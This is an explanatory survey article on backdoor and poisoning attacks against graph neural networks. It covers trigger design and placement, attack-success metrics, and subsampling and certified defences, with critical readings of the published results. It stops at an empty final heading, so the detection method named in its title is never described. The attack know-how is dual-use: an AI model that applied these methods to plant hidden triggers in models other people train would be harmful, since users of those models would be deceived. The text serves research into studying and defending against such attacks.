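# Backdoor attacks on graph neural networks and the detection of poisoned nodes by prediction variance

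## Graph neural networks and attacks on their training data

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input. A graph consists of nodes, the edges that join pairs of them, and usually a row of numbers describing each node. GNNs have become a standard tool for classifying people in social networks, papers in citation records, and chemical compounds. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a small pattern, called the trigger, in a few training examples and usually changes their labels to a chosen class. A model trained on the altered data behaves normally on ordinary inputs but assigns the attacker's class to inputs that carry the trigger. The attack exploits the way a GNN gathers information along edges.

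### Message passing and the graph convolutional network

Two matrices describe a graph with $N$ nodes. The $N \times N$ adjacency matrix $A$ has a 1 in row $i$, column $j$ if an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$, and a 0 otherwise. The feature matrix $X$ has one row for each node. In a citation graph, each node is a paper and each edge is a citation. The features typically record which words from a fixed vocabulary the paper contains, and the label to predict is the paper's topic.

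GNNs work by message passing. In every layer, each node collects the current representations of its neighbours, combines them by a sum or an average, and puts the result through a learned transformation. The graph convolutional network (GCN), which Thomas Kipf and Max Welling introduced in 2016, is a simple version and still a common test model in backdoor research. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense*, the paper that proposed the defence RIGBD, write its update as

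$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,(A+I)\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

Here $H^{(l)}$ holds the node representations that enter layer $l$, one row per node, and $H^{(0)}$ is $X$. The identity matrix $I$ gives every node an edge to itself, so that the layer also uses the node's own features. $\tilde{D}$ is a diagonal matrix whose $i$-th entry, $\tilde{d}_i$, is one more than the number of neighbours of node $i$. $W^{(l)}$ is the weight matrix that the layer learns in training, and $\sigma$ is a non-linear function, typically ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

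For a single node $i$, the formula is a weighted sum over the node and its neighbours, with weight $1/\sqrt{\tilde{d}_i\,\tilde{d}_j}$ for neighbour $j$. A two-layer GCN applies the update twice, so a node's prediction draws on only the features of nodes up to two steps away. The last layer replaces $\sigma$ with a softmax function, which turns a row of scores into probabilities that sum to one. Training adjusts the two weight matrices to lower the cross-entropy loss, which grows as the model assigns less probability to the correct class of a labelled node.

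The weights in that sum suggest that an attacker can more easily influence a node with few neighbours. If a newly added node's only edge leads to node $i$, and node $i$ then has three neighbours in all, the new node's features enter the sum with weight $1/\sqrt{4 \cdot 2} \approx 0.35$. If node $i$ has 99 neighbours, the weight falls to $1/\sqrt{100 \cdot 2} \approx 0.07$, and the 98 other neighbours also affect the result. Zügner and Günnemann (2019) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* that a change elsewhere in the neighbourhood can flip a node's prediction even if the node's own features and edges stay the same.

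Well-connected nodes resist attacks better in practice. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 453,000 experiments re-running seven attacks, with misclassification rates of only 5% to 28% on high-degree nodes, even in models with no defence. Those attacks rewire edges rather than plant a backdoor, but they work through the same weighted sum.

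### Tasks, settings and homophily

In node classification, the model labels individual nodes in one large graph, such as papers in a citation network. In graph classification, each input is a separate graph, such as a molecule or a circuit, and the model gives it a single label. To do this, the model pools all the node representations into one vector after the last layer, often by averaging them. An attacker therefore poisons some nodes of the shared graph in node classification, and some whole graphs in the collection in graph classification.

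Node classification can be transductive or inductive. In transductive learning, the test nodes are present during training with their features and edges, and only their labels are missing. In inductive learning, the model trains on one graph and later classifies nodes that were absent from training. Zhang and colleagues use the inductive setting, with entirely separate training and test graphs. A backdoor attacker must therefore poison the training graph and, after training, attach triggers to nodes in the test graph.

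Homophily is the tendency of edges to join nodes of the same class. A graph is homophilic if it has this property and heterophilic if most of its edges join nodes of different classes. Citation graphs are homophilic because papers mostly cite others on the same topic, so averaging over a paper's neighbours helps to classify it. Defenders can also use homophily to find suspicious edges, because an edge between two very dissimilar nodes stands out in a homophilic graph but hardly at all in a heterophilic one.

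### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors

A classifier that sorts papers by topic can be attacked in several ways. In an evasion attack, the attacker waits until the model has been trained on clean data, then adds a few citations to one paper so that the model misclassifies it. In an ordinary poisoning attack, the attacker adds false citations to the data before training, and the resulting model makes more mistakes, either in general or on papers the attacker has picked. In a backdoor attack, the attacker also changes the data before training, but does so by inventing a few fake papers, linking them to forty real ones and relabeling all forty as, say, "theory". The trained model sorts untouched papers about as well as it would have without the attack, but it files a new paper under "theory" whenever someone links similar fake papers to it.

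*Mitigating the Structural Bias in Graph Adversarial Defenses* (2025) classifies an attack as poisoning if the model is retrained afterwards and as evasion if it is not. Retraining tends to help the attacker when no defence is in place. In experiments by Ngo and colleagues, Nettack, an older attack on individual nodes, caused errors on 27.76% of its targets as an evasion attack with one changed edge, and on 32.48% once the models were trained on the altered graph.

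A backdoor attack interferes at both training and test time, and the test-time part does nothing without the training-time part. In *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) contrast backdoors, which implant a hidden behaviour in the model, with evasion attacks, which perturb the input and leave the model unchanged. A backdoor is also harder to notice than ordinary poisoning, because poisoning may noticeably lower the model's accuracy on held-out data, while a well-made backdoor barely affects it.

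### Metattack, a poisoning attack from 2019

Metattack, the method of Zügner and Günnemann, is by now part of the field's history, and it remains a clear illustration of ordinary poisoning. Earlier attacks on node classifiers went after one chosen node. Metattack set out to lower accuracy across the whole graph, which its inventors wrote as a bilevel problem, one optimisation nested inside another:

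$$\min_{\hat{G} \in \Phi(G)} \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\hat{G})\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\theta}(\hat{G})\big)$$

$G$ is the original graph, $\hat{G}$ the altered one, and $\Phi(G)$ the set of alterations the attacker may make. In the inner problem, the victim trains the model $f$ on the altered graph to find the weights $\theta^*$ that minimise the training loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}$. In the outer problem, the attacker looks for the altered graph whose trained model performs worst. The attacker does not know the labels of the test nodes, so in the strongest version of Metattack they first train a model, treat its predictions for the unlabelled nodes as true labels, and set $\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}$ to the negative of the classification loss on those labels.

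Trying every combination of edge changes is infeasible even on a small graph, so Metattack treats the adjacency matrix $A$ as a hyperparameter, a setting chosen before training. It trains a surrogate model, a simplified two-layer GCN that stands in for the unknown victim, for 100 steps of gradient descent. It then differentiates the classification loss back through all 100 steps with respect to every entry of $A$. This meta-gradient estimates how much adding or removing an edge between each pair of nodes would hurt the model after training. Because an edge is either present or absent, the attack cannot change it by small amounts. It makes the single insertion or deletion estimated to be most damaging, retrains the surrogate, and repeats until it has made the allowed number of changes. To keep the changes inconspicuous, the attack never removes a node's last edge and allows only a marginal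 shift in the distribution of node degrees.

Changing 5% of the edges raised a GCN's error from 16.6% to 24.5% on Cora-ML, a citation graph of 2,810 nodes, and from 6.4% to 22.5% on PolBlogs, a network of political blogs. Most of the changes reduced homophily; on Cora-ML, 71.4% of them inserted edges between nodes of different classes. Reduced homophily alone does not account for the damage, because an attack that used every true label to add random edges between classes and delete random edges within them raised the Cora-ML error only to 18.0%.

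Zügner and Günnemann also tested whether the damage lies in the altered graph or in the weights trained on it, a question that matters for backdoors too. They altered a quarter of Cora-ML's edges, trained one set of weights on the clean graph and another on the altered graph, and tested each set on both graphs. The clean weights scored 85% on the clean graph and 83% on the altered one. The poisoned weights scored only 52% even on the clean graph, which shows that the damage was in the weights and that restoring the graph after training did not undo it.

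Yoon, In and colleagues (2024) showed in *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective* that Metattack mostly alters edges between labelled and unlabelled nodes. Of about 182 edges it altered on the citation graph Citeseer, an average of 177.5 were of this kind, and only 0.5 were between two unlabelled nodes. The researchers traced the imbalance to the surrogate's training loss, which is calculated only on labelled nodes. Their corrected attack reduced a GCN's accuracy on the graph Cora to 75.3%, compared with 76.9% under Metattack and 83.6% with no attack, so the bias had weakened Metattack, but not by much.

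Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, kept the meta-gradient but replaced the one-edge-at-a-time search with projected gradient descent, which adjusts a probability for every possible change and then samples from the result. The resulting attack was often stronger. Their main finding was that each of seven popular defences lost a large part of its reported robustness to an attack built specially for it. Some did worse than an undefended GCN. The original evaluations had used attackers who knew nothing of the defence, which makes almost any defence look good. The same caution applies to tests of backdoor defences.

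Results from Ngo and colleagues, who did not test Metattack, also give reason for caution about published attack figures. Many studies choose target nodes by the model's prediction confidence, which under-represents well-connected nodes and makes attacks look more effective than they are. A deliberately naive attack, which selects edges by node degree and features and uses no gradients, caused the most errors in 18 of the 45 poisoning settings with a defence.

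### What the attacker and the defender know

In security research, a threat model lists the assumptions about what each side knows and can change. For attacks on GNNs, Ngo and colleagues distinguish three levels of knowledge. A white-box attacker sees the model's parameters and the labels, an assumption they call strong and often unrealistic. A black-box attacker sees neither. A grey-box attacker has the training data and its labels but not the victim's model, and trains a surrogate model in its place. Metattack is a grey-box attack that also works with access to only part of the graph. When Zügner and Günnemann limited the attacker to a subgraph with 30% of the nodes and allowed changes to 10% of the edges, the GCN's error on Cora-ML still rose to 21.2%.

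The usual backdoor threat model for node classification is close to grey-box. In the version that Zhang and colleagues use, the attacker prepares the attack using the training graph. The attacker picks a small set of nodes, attaches a trigger of one or more new nodes to each, and assigns the chosen nodes to the target class, which is the class the attacker wants triggered inputs to receive. Clean-label attacks skip the relabelling. The trigger can be a fixed pattern or the output of a small trained network. The attacker does not control the training procedure but can attach triggers to nodes in the test graph after training. Zhang and colleagues justify the focus on added nodes with an example from social media, where creating fake accounts and connecting them to a user is easier than editing that user's profile.

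In their experiments, the attacker poisons only 40 nodes on Cora (about 1.5% of all nodes) and 565 on the much larger graph OGB-arxiv (about 0.3%). Each poisoned node has at most three trigger nodes. Yang and colleagues allow only 10 poisoned nodes on Cora, so the two papers' results on that graph come from attacks of quite different sizes.

The defender has the poisoned training graph and may train any model on it, but does not know which nodes carry triggers or which class is the target. At test time, the model receives a new graph containing triggered and ordinary nodes, and should classify both correctly.

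### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Backdoor attacks are evaluated by clean accuracy, the share of untriggered test inputs that the model classifies correctly, and attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered test inputs that it assigns to the target class. *GRAFT* (2026), a study of backdoors in GNNs for hardware security, writes the ASR as $N_{\text{suc}}/N_{\text{att}}$, the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attacked samples. Zhang and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both follow the usual protocol for node classification, which uses 80% of the graph for training and 20% for testing. Half of the test nodes receive triggers and are used to measure the ASR, while the other half stay clean and are used to measure clean accuracy.

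An effective backdoor has both a high attack success rate (ASR) and high clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues report a backdoored GCN on OGB-arxiv that assigned the target class to 95.63% of triggered nodes. Its clean accuracy was 65.72%, against 65.8% for a model trained on clean data, so checking accuracy would not reveal the backdoor. A second attack in the same experiments reached an ASR of 98.82% but cut clean accuracy to 63.95%. *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) reports that nearly all the attacks it compared lowered clean accuracy to some degree.

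The ASR has a trap in it. Some test nodes belong to the target class already, and a model that puts such a node in the target class has made no mistake. *Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models* (2025) defines the ASR as the proportion of triggered samples "misclassified into the target class", which taken literally can never count these nodes as successes. Other definitions simply count every triggered input that ends up there. Suppose that 100 test nodes carry triggers and that 20 of them truly belong to the target class:

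| Model | True members placed in the target class | Other nodes placed in the target class | ASR over all 100 | ASR over the other 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean data | 18 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 22% | 5% |
| Backdoored | 20 of 20 | 72 of 80 | 92% | 90% |
| Free of errors | 20 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 20% | 0% |

The two ways of counting give nearly the same attack success rate (ASR) for a strong attack, but they differ more at low rates, where defences are compared. If the count includes all 100 nodes, a model that makes no errors has an ASR of 20%, because 20 of the nodes belong to the target class. A defence can then report an ASR near zero only by misclassifying nodes that belong to that class. Leaving those nodes out of the count removes the problem.

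Zhang and colleagues trained a GCN on clean data, then attached triggers to test nodes and measured an ASR of 34.72% on Cora and 5.4% on OGB-arxiv. They compare these figures with the 14.29% and 2.5% expected from random guessing among the classes, and conclude that triggers which imitate the neighbours of target-class nodes can mislead even a clean model. They may well be right, but in describing their protocol they don't mention excluding nodes already in the target class. If the count includes those nodes, part of the 34.72% is just correct classification.

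### Benchmark graphs

Nearly all the evidence on node classification comes from a handful of public graphs. Cora, Citeseer and PubMed are small citation networks, OGB-arxiv is a larger one built from papers on the arXiv preprint server, and Chameleon and Squirrel are networks of linked Wikipedia pages. Ngo and colleagues list them as follows:

| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Classes | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
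| Cora | 2,708 | 5,069 | 7 | homophilic |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 3,668 | 6 | homophilic |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,325 | 3 | homophilic |
| Chameleon | 2,277 | 36,101 | 5 | heterophilic |
| Squirrel | 5,201 | 217,073 | 5 | heterophilic |
| OGB-arxiv | 169,343 | 1,166,243 | 40 | large-scale |

The edge counts for Cora and Citeseer are probably a little low, because they match those that Yoon and colleagues give for only the largest connected component of each graph, with 2,485 and 2,110 nodes. Either way, the citation graphs are sparse. Cora has roughly two edges per node and OGB-arxiv about seven, compared with more than forty for Squirrel. Backdoor papers also use Flickr, where a GCN classifies well under half of the nodes correctly, and Physics, where it classifies more than 95% correctly.

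Ngo and colleagues call even OGB-arxiv small by industry standards. Only three of their seven attacks, one of them the naive baseline, could complete the full evaluation on it within 120 hours, and they doubt that most existing attacks would be practical against real deployments. This doubt applies only partly to backdoor attacks. Zhang and colleagues were able to run them on OGB-arxiv because the attacker designs a few hundred small triggers instead of searching over every possible edge in the graph. The difference in average degree between benchmarks and real networks is a bigger problem than the difference in size, since real networks tend to be much denser than Cora and well-connected nodes are harder to influence.

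### Attacks on deployed systems

None of these papers documents a backdoor attack on a deployed GNN. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical medical-diagnosis network in which an attacker hides triggers among the training records. *GRAFT*, which seems closest to practice, tests its attack on two public collections of benchmark circuits, TrustHub and ISCAS-85. Because these papers study methods, the absence of reported cases in them is weak evidence that no such attacks have occurred. A company that found a backdoor would have little reason to publish it, and a successful backdoor is designed to leave the model's ordinary accuracy almost unchanged.

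## Backdoors in graph classification

The simplest graph backdoors target models that classify whole graphs. *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2020) described one of the first, usually called SBA (subgraph-based attack). The attacker uses the same small random graph as the trigger every time. GTA, the other early attack, tailors its trigger to each input.

### A fixed random subgraph

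To plant an SBA trigger of $t$ nodes, the attacker picks $t$ nodes at random in a training graph and replaces the edges among them with the trigger's edges. The number of nodes and the edges between the chosen nodes and the rest of the graph do not change. The attacker repeats this in a few percent of the training graphs and relabels them all as the target class. After training, the same operation on a new graph should make the model assign it to that class, and the attacker does not need to see the model at any stage.

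The attack has four settings. Trigger size is the number of nodes in the trigger, $t$. Trigger density is the share of possible edges that the trigger contains, $\rho = 2e/(t(t-1))$ for a trigger with $e$ edges. The other two settings are the random-graph model that generates the trigger and the poisoning rate, which is the share of training graphs that the attacker alters. By default, Zhang, Jia and colleagues made the trigger 20% of the size of an average graph, with a density of 0.8, and poisoned 5% of the training graphs.

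The SBA experiments used three datasets. Bitcoin has 658 graphs, each showing a transaction and the transactions linked to it by payments, and the task is to identify illicit transactions. Twitter has 1,481 graphs, each showing a user and the accounts around them, labelled fake or genuine. COLLAB has 5,000 graphs of physicists and their collaborators, labelled by field. A Twitter graph has 63 nodes on average, so the default trigger has 13 nodes, about a fifth of the graph, and about 62 of the 78 possible edges between them.

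The attack success rate (ASR) here covers only graphs from outside the target class, which avoids the counting problem described earlier. The researchers also measured what happens when the attacker does only half the job. These are the rates for a graph isomorphism network (GIN), a GNN that adds up neighbours' representations instead of averaging them:

| Where the trigger appears | Bitcoin | Twitter | COLLAB |
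|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 40% | 19% | 25% |
| Training graphs only | 45% | 28% | 37% |
| Test graphs only | 51% | 24% | 52% |
| Both | 78% | 82% | 75% |

The third row matters most for judging the backdoor. A clean model already puts 52% of triggered COLLAB graphs in the target class because the rewiring itself causes errors. Planting the backdoor raises the share by 23 percentage points on COLLAB, 27 on Bitcoin and 58 on Twitter. The backdoor appears to account for most of the attack's success only on Twitter. Accuracy on graphs without the trigger fell slightly, for example from 71% to 69% on Twitter.

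A larger trigger, a denser trigger and a higher poisoning rate each raised the ASR. The ASR reached 90% on Twitter with a trigger of 30% of the average graph size. Triggers generated with the Erdős–Rényi model, which joins each pair of nodes independently with a fixed probability, worked better than triggers from two models that imitate real networks. These were the small-world model, which randomly rewires some links in a ring of neighbouring nodes, and preferential attachment, in which new nodes are more likely to link to well-connected ones. The researchers suspect that the realistic triggers look too much like ordinary parts of the graphs for the classifier to learn them as a signal.

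Another test supports that explanation. Zhang, Jia and colleagues thinned out the Twitter graphs to average densities between 0.1 and 0.5 and attacked each version with a trigger of density 0.3. The ASR generally fell as the graphs became denser, but it also dipped when the graphs had the same density as the trigger. A trigger works best when it stands out from the graph, and this should also make it easy to find.

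In one experiment, the attacker drew a new random trigger for every poisoned graph and every test graph, keeping only the size and density fixed. The ASR on Twitter barely changed, from 82% to 81%. The model probably learned to recognise an unusually dense patch of roughly the right size. Such a patch also gives its nodes unusual features, because these datasets use each node's degree as its only feature. The researchers suggest instead that the random triggers may often be isomorphic, meaning identical apart from the order of their nodes. That is plausible for three-node triggers, but two random 13-node graphs almost never match.

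### Placement, features and pooling

When a graph classifier pools its nodes by averaging (mean pooling), the vector for a graph of $n$ nodes is

$$z_G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{v} h_v$$

where $h_v$ is the representation of node $v$ after the last layer. If a trigger changes the representations of $m$ nodes by $\delta$ on average, $z_G$ moves by $(m/n)\,\delta$. This explains why trigger size relative to graph size matters so much. The formula contains no positions, so the final classifier cannot tell where in the graph the change took place. Placement still matters indirectly, for two reasons: the trigger overwrites whatever was there before, and message passing spreads its influence to neighbouring nodes, of which some positions have many more than others.

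On Twitter, placing the SBA trigger on random nodes gave an ASR of 82%, compared with 68% on the highest-degree nodes, 55% on the lowest-degree nodes and 28% on a densely connected group. The 28% makes sense if the model detects dense patches, because replacing one dense patch with another changes little. But on Bitcoin and COLLAB, no strategy differed from random placement by more than five percentage points.

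In *Explainability-based Backdoor Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Xue and Picek (2021) chose trigger positions with GNNExplainer, a tool that finds the small part of a graph that most influences a model's prediction. They ranked every node by importance and put the trigger on the most important nodes, the least important ones or random ones. On Mutagenicity, a set of 4,337 molecules, a GIN gave ASRs of 93.66%, 97.69% and 98.24% respectively. With GraphSAGE, another common GNN, the figures were 73.55%, 82.24% and 79.73%. The choice of model therefore affected the ASR more than the trigger's position did. Xu and colleagues think that overwriting the most important nodes blurs the difference between classes, leaving the network less capacity to learn the trigger.

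They recommend the least important nodes, arguing that a defender is less likely to look there, but they did not test this against any detector. *Motif-Backdoor* (2022) instead shortlists structurally important nodes and then ranks them by the effect of dropping them from the graph. Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack of Graph Neural Networks Based on Subgraph Trigger*, also attack the most important nodes, which they find by combining local and global measures of structure. Xu and Abad (2023), in *Rethinking the Trigger-injecting Position in Graph Backdoor Attack*, observed that most graph backdoors still used random positions. That seems a reasonable default, since placement made little difference outside the Twitter data.

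An attacker can do more by changing node features as well as edges. Rewiring a molecule's bonds changes which atoms' features a GCN mixes, but it cannot add an element that the molecule lacks. Sheng and colleagues therefore gave their triggers both features and edges, drawing each trigger node's type from the distribution of node types in the target class.

Sun and Dai (2025), in *A Semantic and Clean-label Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks*, use a trigger without edges. It is a type of node that already occurs in the data, such as a particular chemical element, which is why they call it semantic. The attacker takes some training graphs that truly belong to the target class and replaces one to three random nodes in each with the trigger type, leaving every edge and label unchanged. At test time, the same replacement in a graph from another class should make the model assign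 that graph to the target class.

In clean-label attacks of this sort, the poisoned graphs already look like the target class, so the model can classify them correctly without learning the trigger. If the trigger type is also common in other classes, the model will learn from those graphs to ignore it. To avoid this, Sun and Dai calculate the degree centrality (degree divided by $n-1$) of every node in graphs outside the target class, add up the values for each node type, and choose the type with the lowest total. Because they add rather than average, the method tends to pick rare types.

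They tested the attack on a three-layer GCN with mean pooling. AIDS, NCI1, Mutagenicity and BZR_MD are sets of molecules. TWITTER contains graphs built from the words of single tweets, unlike the dataset of the same name in the SBA experiments. The table gives ASRs with 3% of the training set poisoned. The structural baseline is an earlier clean-label attack that inserts a random subgraph. The last column is the target class's share of the whole dataset, calculated from the published class sizes.

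| Dataset | Average nodes per graph | One trigger node | Three trigger nodes | Structural baseline | Share of target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 15.7 | 98.20% | 100% | 19.64% | 20% |
| NCI1 | 29.9 | 96.13% | 99.56% | 57.59% | 50% |
| Mutagenicity | 30.3 | 91.16% | 99.65% | 56.50% | 45% |
| BZR_MD | 21.3 | 86.45% | 99.68% | 42.16% | 49% |
| TWITTER | 4.0 | 98.92% | 99.98% | 58.12% | 47% |

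Clean accuracy stayed within about a percentage point of the original. Changing one atom in a 30-atom molecule alters the graph far less than SBA's rewiring does, and it worked nine times out of ten. The TWITTER result is less impressive because replacing three nodes out of four leaves little of the original tweet.

Sun and Dai attribute the baseline's low ASR figures to the lack of feature information, but the figures are also close to the target class's share of the data. The paper's definition of ASR does not exclude test graphs already in the target class. If those graphs were counted, a model that ignored the trigger would produce roughly the same figures, so the structural trigger may have had almost no effect. Structural triggers can work on molecules, though, since Xu and colleagues got above 97% on Mutagenicity with a GIN and changed labels.

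### Several triggers in one model

SBA and the semantic attack each have one target class. *BadImplant* (Khan, Miah and Bi, 2026) plants several triggers in the same model, each leading to a different class. It also keeps all the original nodes and edges instead of replacing part of the graph. The attacker adds the trigger as new nodes and joins it to a random node of the original graph, by default with a single edge. Each trigger is a separate Erdős–Rényi graph, with its own random features if the dataset has node features.

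With three triggers and a GCN, the two methods compared as follows. Each cell lists the ASRs of the three triggers.

| Dataset | Clean model's accuracy | Replacement: ASRs | Replacement: accuracy | Injection: ASRs | Injection: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.60% | 2.50, 21.90, 78.12% | 18.06% | 99.82, 99.94, 99.85% | 90.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.56% | 99.26, 99.00, 99.52% | 51.67% | 99.95, 99.89, 99.94% | 51.81% |
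| ENZYMES | 59.17% | 19.80, 14.00, 75.49% | 25.00% | 93.07, 89.00, 94.11% | 55.83% |
| Reddit-Multi-12k | 49.64% | 58.49, 87.00, 57.14% | 48.72% | 99.64, 98.76, 98.72% | 49.14% |
| Reddit-Multi-5k | 56.56% | 64.04, 82.29, 37.36% | 56.46% | 98.85, 99.25, 96.38% | 56.26% |

MNIST and CIFAR-10 are image collections converted into graphs. Injection outperforms replacement on every dataset, though only barely on CIFAR-10. Khan and colleagues argue that replacement distorts the original graphs and makes the triggers interfere with one another. The Reddit results fit this explanation. The drop from 90.60% to 18.06% accuracy on MNIST is harder to believe, because replacement lowered accuracy by only two or three points in the SBA experiments. The drop may partly reflect how the researchers set up the comparison.

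On CIFAR-10, the number of connecting edges and the trigger's density and size hardly mattered. Even a trigger of about three nodes, 2% of the average graph size, had ASRs of at least 99%. Reddit graphs have no node features, so the model can recognise a trigger only by its structure, and the settings needed careful tuning. Large triggers worked best at low density and small ones at higher density, with the best average ASR at a size of 10% and a density of 20%. The SBA experiments suggest that Reddit is harder because a model that treats random subgraphs of equal size and density as interchangeable will struggle to link three of them to three different classes.

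The attack also scales to all ten CIFAR-10 classes, where the ASR averages 99.87% and accuracy falls from 52.56% to 49.43%. The stated poisoning rate is 5%, but it applies separately to each trigger and to each class other than that trigger's target. With ten classes of equal size, three triggers therefore poison about 13.5% of the training set, and ten triggers about 45%. An attacker who controls nearly half of the training data is much stronger than the one in the SBA threat model.

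Khan and colleagues also report that random placement works better than placement by degree or similarity, lowering accuracy by 0.75 points compared with 2.46 to 2.96. They say the test used Reddit-Multi-12k, but the figures for random placement match their main CIFAR-10 result rather than their Reddit result. The comparison may mix two datasets, so it adds little to the evidence on placement.

### Majority votes over random subsamples

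Zhang, Jia and colleagues proposed SBA along with a defence that uses randomized subsampling, a method other researchers had developed for images. The defender randomly chooses $z$ of the $s = n(n-1)/2$ pairs of nodes in an $n$-node test graph, keeps any edges that join a chosen pair, and deletes the rest. The model then classifies the thinned graph. The defender repeats this process, 100 times by default, and takes the most common label. A small trigger should be missing or badly damaged in most of the thinned graphs, so the original class should win the vote.

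By default, the defender keeps only 10% of the pairs. This cuts an average Twitter graph from roughly 1,000 edges to roughly 100, making it very different from the training graphs. On these thinned graphs, a normally trained model's clean accuracy dropped to 48% on this two-class problem, and the ASR rose to 97%. Thinning the training graphs in the same way brought clean accuracy back to 71%.

Zhang, Jia and colleagues report that the defence reduced the ASR of the default trigger on Twitter by 39 percentage points and lowered accuracy by two points. A separate comparison gives a fall of 47 points, from 82% to 35%, so the exact size of the gain is unclear. The defence lowered the ASR by less than one point when the trigger grew to 30% of the average graph size. Keeping more pairs improved accuracy but also let more of the trigger through. Using more than about ten subsamples hardly changed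 the results.

*Transferable Graph Backdoor Attack* (2022) tests this defence against a different attack, TRAP, with the same 10% ratio and ten subsamples. The ASR fell, but the accuracy of both clean and backdoored models dropped sharply. The paper's explanation is that TRAP changes the graph so little that subsampling cannot completely destroy the trigger. This is hard to reconcile with the logic of the defence, since random subsamples are most likely to miss small changes.

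Khan and colleagues tested randomized smoothing, a defence with a similar name that works differently. They added Gaussian noise to the node features, classified 100 noisy copies and took a vote. On MNIST the average ASR stayed above 90% even when the noise cut clean accuracy from 90% to 60%. On the two Reddit datasets the ASR stayed around 99% throughout. But this noise leaves every edge in place, so the experiment does not show how BadImplant would fare against edge removal.

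Edge removal may do poorly against it, because a GNN with mean pooling averages over all nodes, including those in disconnected parts of the graph. Even if the defender cuts the one edge that joins an injected trigger to the original graph, the trigger nodes still contribute their features to the pooled vector. Edge removal may also do poorly against the semantic attack, which has no trigger edges to cut. SBA is more vulnerable to edge removal because its trigger consists entirely of edges.

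### What a certificate guarantees

Voting has an advantage over most defences because it comes with a certificate, a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the prediction for a given input.

The argument is short. Suppose the attacker's trigger changes $R$ of the $s$ pairs in a graph by adding or deleting edges. A random choice of $z$ pairs misses all of these changes with probability

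$$P_{\text{miss}} = \binom{s-R}{z} \Big/ \binom{s}{z}$$

When that happens, the thinned graph is exactly the same as it would have been without the trigger, so the model must give the same answer. Let $p$ be the probability that the model assigns label $l$ to a thinned version of the untriggered graph. In the worst case, every subsample that touches the trigger turns against $l$, and the probability falls to no less than $p - (1 - P_{\text{miss}})$. As long as this is above one half, $l$ still wins the vote. Rearranging gives the condition that Zhang, Jia and colleagues use:

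$$\binom{s-R}{z} > (1.5 - p)\binom{s}{z}$$

The defender cannot know $p$ exactly, so they estimate it from the votes and use a lower bound that holds with 99.9% confidence. A trigger of $T$ nodes changes at most $T(T-1)/2$ pairs, so the certified trigger size is the largest $T$ that satisfies the condition with $R = T(T-1)/2$.

These sizes are tiny. An average Twitter graph has 63 nodes and 1,953 node pairs, of which each subsample keeps 196. Even if all 100 votes agree, the lower bound on $p$ is only about 0.933, and the condition holds for at most five changed pairs, which covers a trigger of three nodes. Infinitely many unanimous votes would cover a trigger of four nodes, but the default SBA trigger has 13. Consistent with this, no Twitter test graph in the experiments had a certified size as large as 10% of the average graph.

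The 39-point improvement on Twitter is far beyond what the theory guarantees. If the 13-node trigger changes about half of its 78 pairs, fewer than 2% of the subsamples will contain none of the changed pairs. The defence must have worked because a trigger with nine tenths of its pairs removed is often too weak to activate the backdoor. The proof does not guarantee this, and it was no longer true with a 19-node trigger.

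The certificate also treats the model as fixed. It applies even to a backdoored model, but it guarantees only that adding a small trigger will not change the answer, which may already have been wrong. *Flexible Noise Based Robustness Certification Against Backdoor Attacks in Graph Neural Networks* (Kato, Meguro and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to cover the poisoned training data as well as the triggered test graph. The method draws 1,000 random subsets of 50 training graphs, adds noise to them, and trains a separate GCN on each. Each model then votes on a noisy copy of the test graph. A few poisoned graphs can appear in only some of the subsets, and the noise blurs the trigger where they do.

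Their noise both adds and deletes edges. It leaves a non-edge unchanged with probability $q_0$ and an edge unchanged with probability $q_1$, whereas earlier work used one probability for both. To calculate the guarantee, they consider the worst-case ensemble that would still produce the observed votes, which outputs the winning label only on the noisy data most characteristic of an unpoisoned dataset. They certify the prediction if the winning label would keep its lead even in this case.

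Certified accuracy is the share of test graphs that the ensemble classifies correctly and for which the guarantee holds. If an attacker poisons ten training graphs and changes one edge in each of them and one in the test graph, certified accuracy is 71.05% on the molecule set MUTAG, compared with 63.15% for the single-probability baseline. On DHFR it is 40.13% against 18.42%, and on NCI1 only 16% against 13%. AIDS is an outlier, with certified accuracy of about 80% even if the attacker changes one edge in each of the 500 training graphs.

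Kato and colleagues credit the gains to the two separate probabilities, but heavier noise could also explain them. When an attacker turns a non-edge into an edge, the chance of finding an edge there after the noise rises from $1-q_0$ to $q_1$, a difference of $q_0+q_1-1$. The smaller this difference, the less the attacker achieves with each change. For all four datasets, the chosen probabilities add up to 1.1, so the difference is 0.1. They tested the baseline, which requires equal probabilities, only at 0.6 or above, so its difference was at least 0.2. Testing the baseline with both probabilities set to 0.55 would show how much of the gain comes from heavier noise.

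Realistic triggers remain a problem for most of these datasets. An SBA trigger covering 20% of an average NCI1 graph has six nodes and can change up to 15 edges, but certified accuracy on NCI1 falls to 9% with only five poisoned graphs and five changed edges in each. On AIDS, it is still 73% with 15 poisoned graphs and 40 changed edges. However, the guarantee assumes that the attacker doesn't change node features, and Sun and Dai reached 98.20% on datasets that include AIDS by changing only the type of one node.

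### Detecting poisoned graphs

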